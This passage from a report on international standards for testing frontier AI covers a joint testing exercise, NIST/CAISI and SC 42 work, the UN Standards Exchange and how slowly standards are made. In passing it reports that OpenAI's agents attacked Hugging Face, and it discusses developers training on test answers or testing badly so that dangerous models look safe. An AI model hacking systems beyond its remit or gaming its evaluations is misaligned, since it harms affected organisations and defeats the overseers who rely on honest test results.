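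| What the evaluators examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Two other prompts, on Intercode | Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and Model F from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Twice as much text per attempt | Almost no extra successes |
| Up to ten attempts at each task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Faults in the test computers | Present in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed |

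Most of these effects are modest, but they could still determine whether a model exceeds a legal limit. If a law had set the limit on Intercode at 65%, Model E would have exceeded it with the original prompt and stayed below it with either of the other prompts. The number of attempts could matter more. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so its score would have been much higher under a law that counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

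The evaluators also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the full report, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F was less sensitive. *International joint testing exercise*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the same work, swaps the two models. The standardised format promised in Paris would make such a mistake easier to spot.

### Who could write the tests

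The Paris Declaration names the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science as a body that could make evaluation methods more comparable. The network has started this work with its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which advises outside evaluators on running existing automated tests. Most of these tests measure capability, so they can show that a model is able to hack a company, but not whether it would do so without being asked, which was the problem when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

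China does not belong to the network, and the American government would probably resist inviting it. NIST says that American participation is meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Both countries belong to SC 42, which makes it a better place to agree on a test for Chinese and American models. SC 42 is working with ISO and IEC's software engineering subcommittee on ISO/IEC 42119, a series about testing AI. One planned part covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. But SC 42 has to satisfy dozens of national bodies, and many of the people with recent experience of frontier models work at the institutes or the companies.

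National institutes can also set standards in practice by testing the most important models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Two of the companies missing from the Paris list therefore allow testing by the US government. CAISI has also asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmark tests, Executive Gov reported. Kelley (2026) explains in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's newest evaluation platform uses exclusive data. This should make it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

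AI companies have their own group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It publishes advice on testing for dangerous capabilities, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The companies know their models better than any committee does and can write tests quickly, but those tests would decide whether they may sell their own products.

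Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes doubts about their science and independence. Companies usually decide what these evaluators may see, much as they choose their own ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful once evaluators have access. An agreed method would help, because an evaluator could then report which parts of the test the company had not allowed.

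### The Standards Exchange and the Seoul summit

To bring this scattered work together, the UN advisory body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed an AI Standards Exchange. Standards bodies, companies, civil society groups and the UN's scientific panel would use it to keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, debate the quality of these standards and look for gaps. ICC noted that the Global Digital Compact asked standards bodies to work together on standards that uphold "safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights".

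ISO, IEC and ITU opened a public database of AI standards under the Exchange's name in July 2025. A regulator can use it to find out which standards exist. The proposal also calls for judging their quality, which would be more valuable but more awkward, because the three organisations would have to criticise one another's work.

In December 2025 the three organisations held an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul and issued a joint statement. They promised to consider the social effects of AI as well as its technical performance, pay more attention to human rights, involve a wider range of people and help countries build expertise. These aims are sensible for standards in general and respond to the complaint that engineers from large companies write the rules, but they do not commit anyone to a test or a threshold for frontier models.

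ITU has since launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At its first meeting, the commission called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI, and ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, argued in September 2026 that standards can turn broad safety commitments into practical requirements, Stokel-Walker reported. Standards can do this once governments have decided what they want, such as a limit of "no more than 25 break-ins". An engineer could turn that limit into a test procedure but could not derive it from the Paris Declaration.

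Britain may take this up next. Andy Burnham said that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to advance international AI standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because it includes the United States and China. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants international agreement before it passes its own dedicated AI law. If other governments also wait, they may agree on standards that no law requires anyone to follow.

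### Three years against a few months

An ISO/IEC standard takes about three years. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reported that the network published its test of agents in July 2025. If SC 42 had started a standard on testing agents that month, the standard would be due in mid-2028.

By the time OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face a year later, the models in that exercise were already poor guides to what the most capable models could do. They had solved only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks, and Model E had got stuck repeating nearly the same reasoning in 55% of the analysed runs. A committee working from the 2025 results might reasonably have capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), because doubling that allowance achieved almost nothing. The AI Security Institute warns that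 such a cap could hide what more capable models can do. If it did, tests that followed the standard would make dangerous models look safe.

One answer from defenders of standards is to publish something faster. The network's members discussed best practices in San Diego in December 2025 and had a finished document by July 2026. ISO can produce a workshop agreement, which skips the usual series of national votes, in about a year. A national body can also submit an existing standard directly to the enquiry vote, which saves most of the drafting time. These methods could cut the delay by a year or two, but fewer countries would have a say in the text, and publishing faster would not give it any more legal force.

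The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models took less than a year to write, and developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. ICC describes it as a bridge until formal standards are ready. The code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, whereas the Paris Declaration calls only for "timely" information. The code is much less specific about dangerous capabilities, because developers decide for themselves which levels of risk are acceptable.

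A more promising answer is to standardise the method of testing and leave the threshold to governments. The standard would require evaluators to report the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, any faults in the test computers and how the score changed with more computing power. A government could then lower its limit from 25 break-ins to 15 within weeks without a rewrite of the standard. The reporting rules would have prevented the confusion over GSM8K, and would make it harder for a developer to get a low score by testing badly. They would not help a country whose government never set a limit.

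Methods also go out of date, though more slowly than thresholds. Once every new model solves all 50 practice networks, the test can no longer distinguish between them. ISO normally reviews an international standard within five years, which is far too late. Even a partial update can take about two years, as SC 42's amendment on generative AI did. Scheduling a review every six months would achieve little if each change needed the same votes.

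ISO updates some lists more quickly by letting a small maintenance agency change them without a new vote on the whole standard. The agency for two-letter country codes gave South Sudan its code about a month after independence in 2011. A similar agency could replace old hacking tasks with harder ones and keep the new ones secret from developers. Its decisions would be far more controversial than those about country codes, because a harder set of tasks could make a dangerous model appear safe, and an easier set could stop the sale of a harmless one. It would need experts whom both American and Chinese developers trust.

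None of these procedures can answer open scientific questions, such as how to predict a model's behaviour in use from pre-release tests. Incident reports are a better subject for an early standard because they describe events that have already happened, and they could show evaluators which failures their tests missed.
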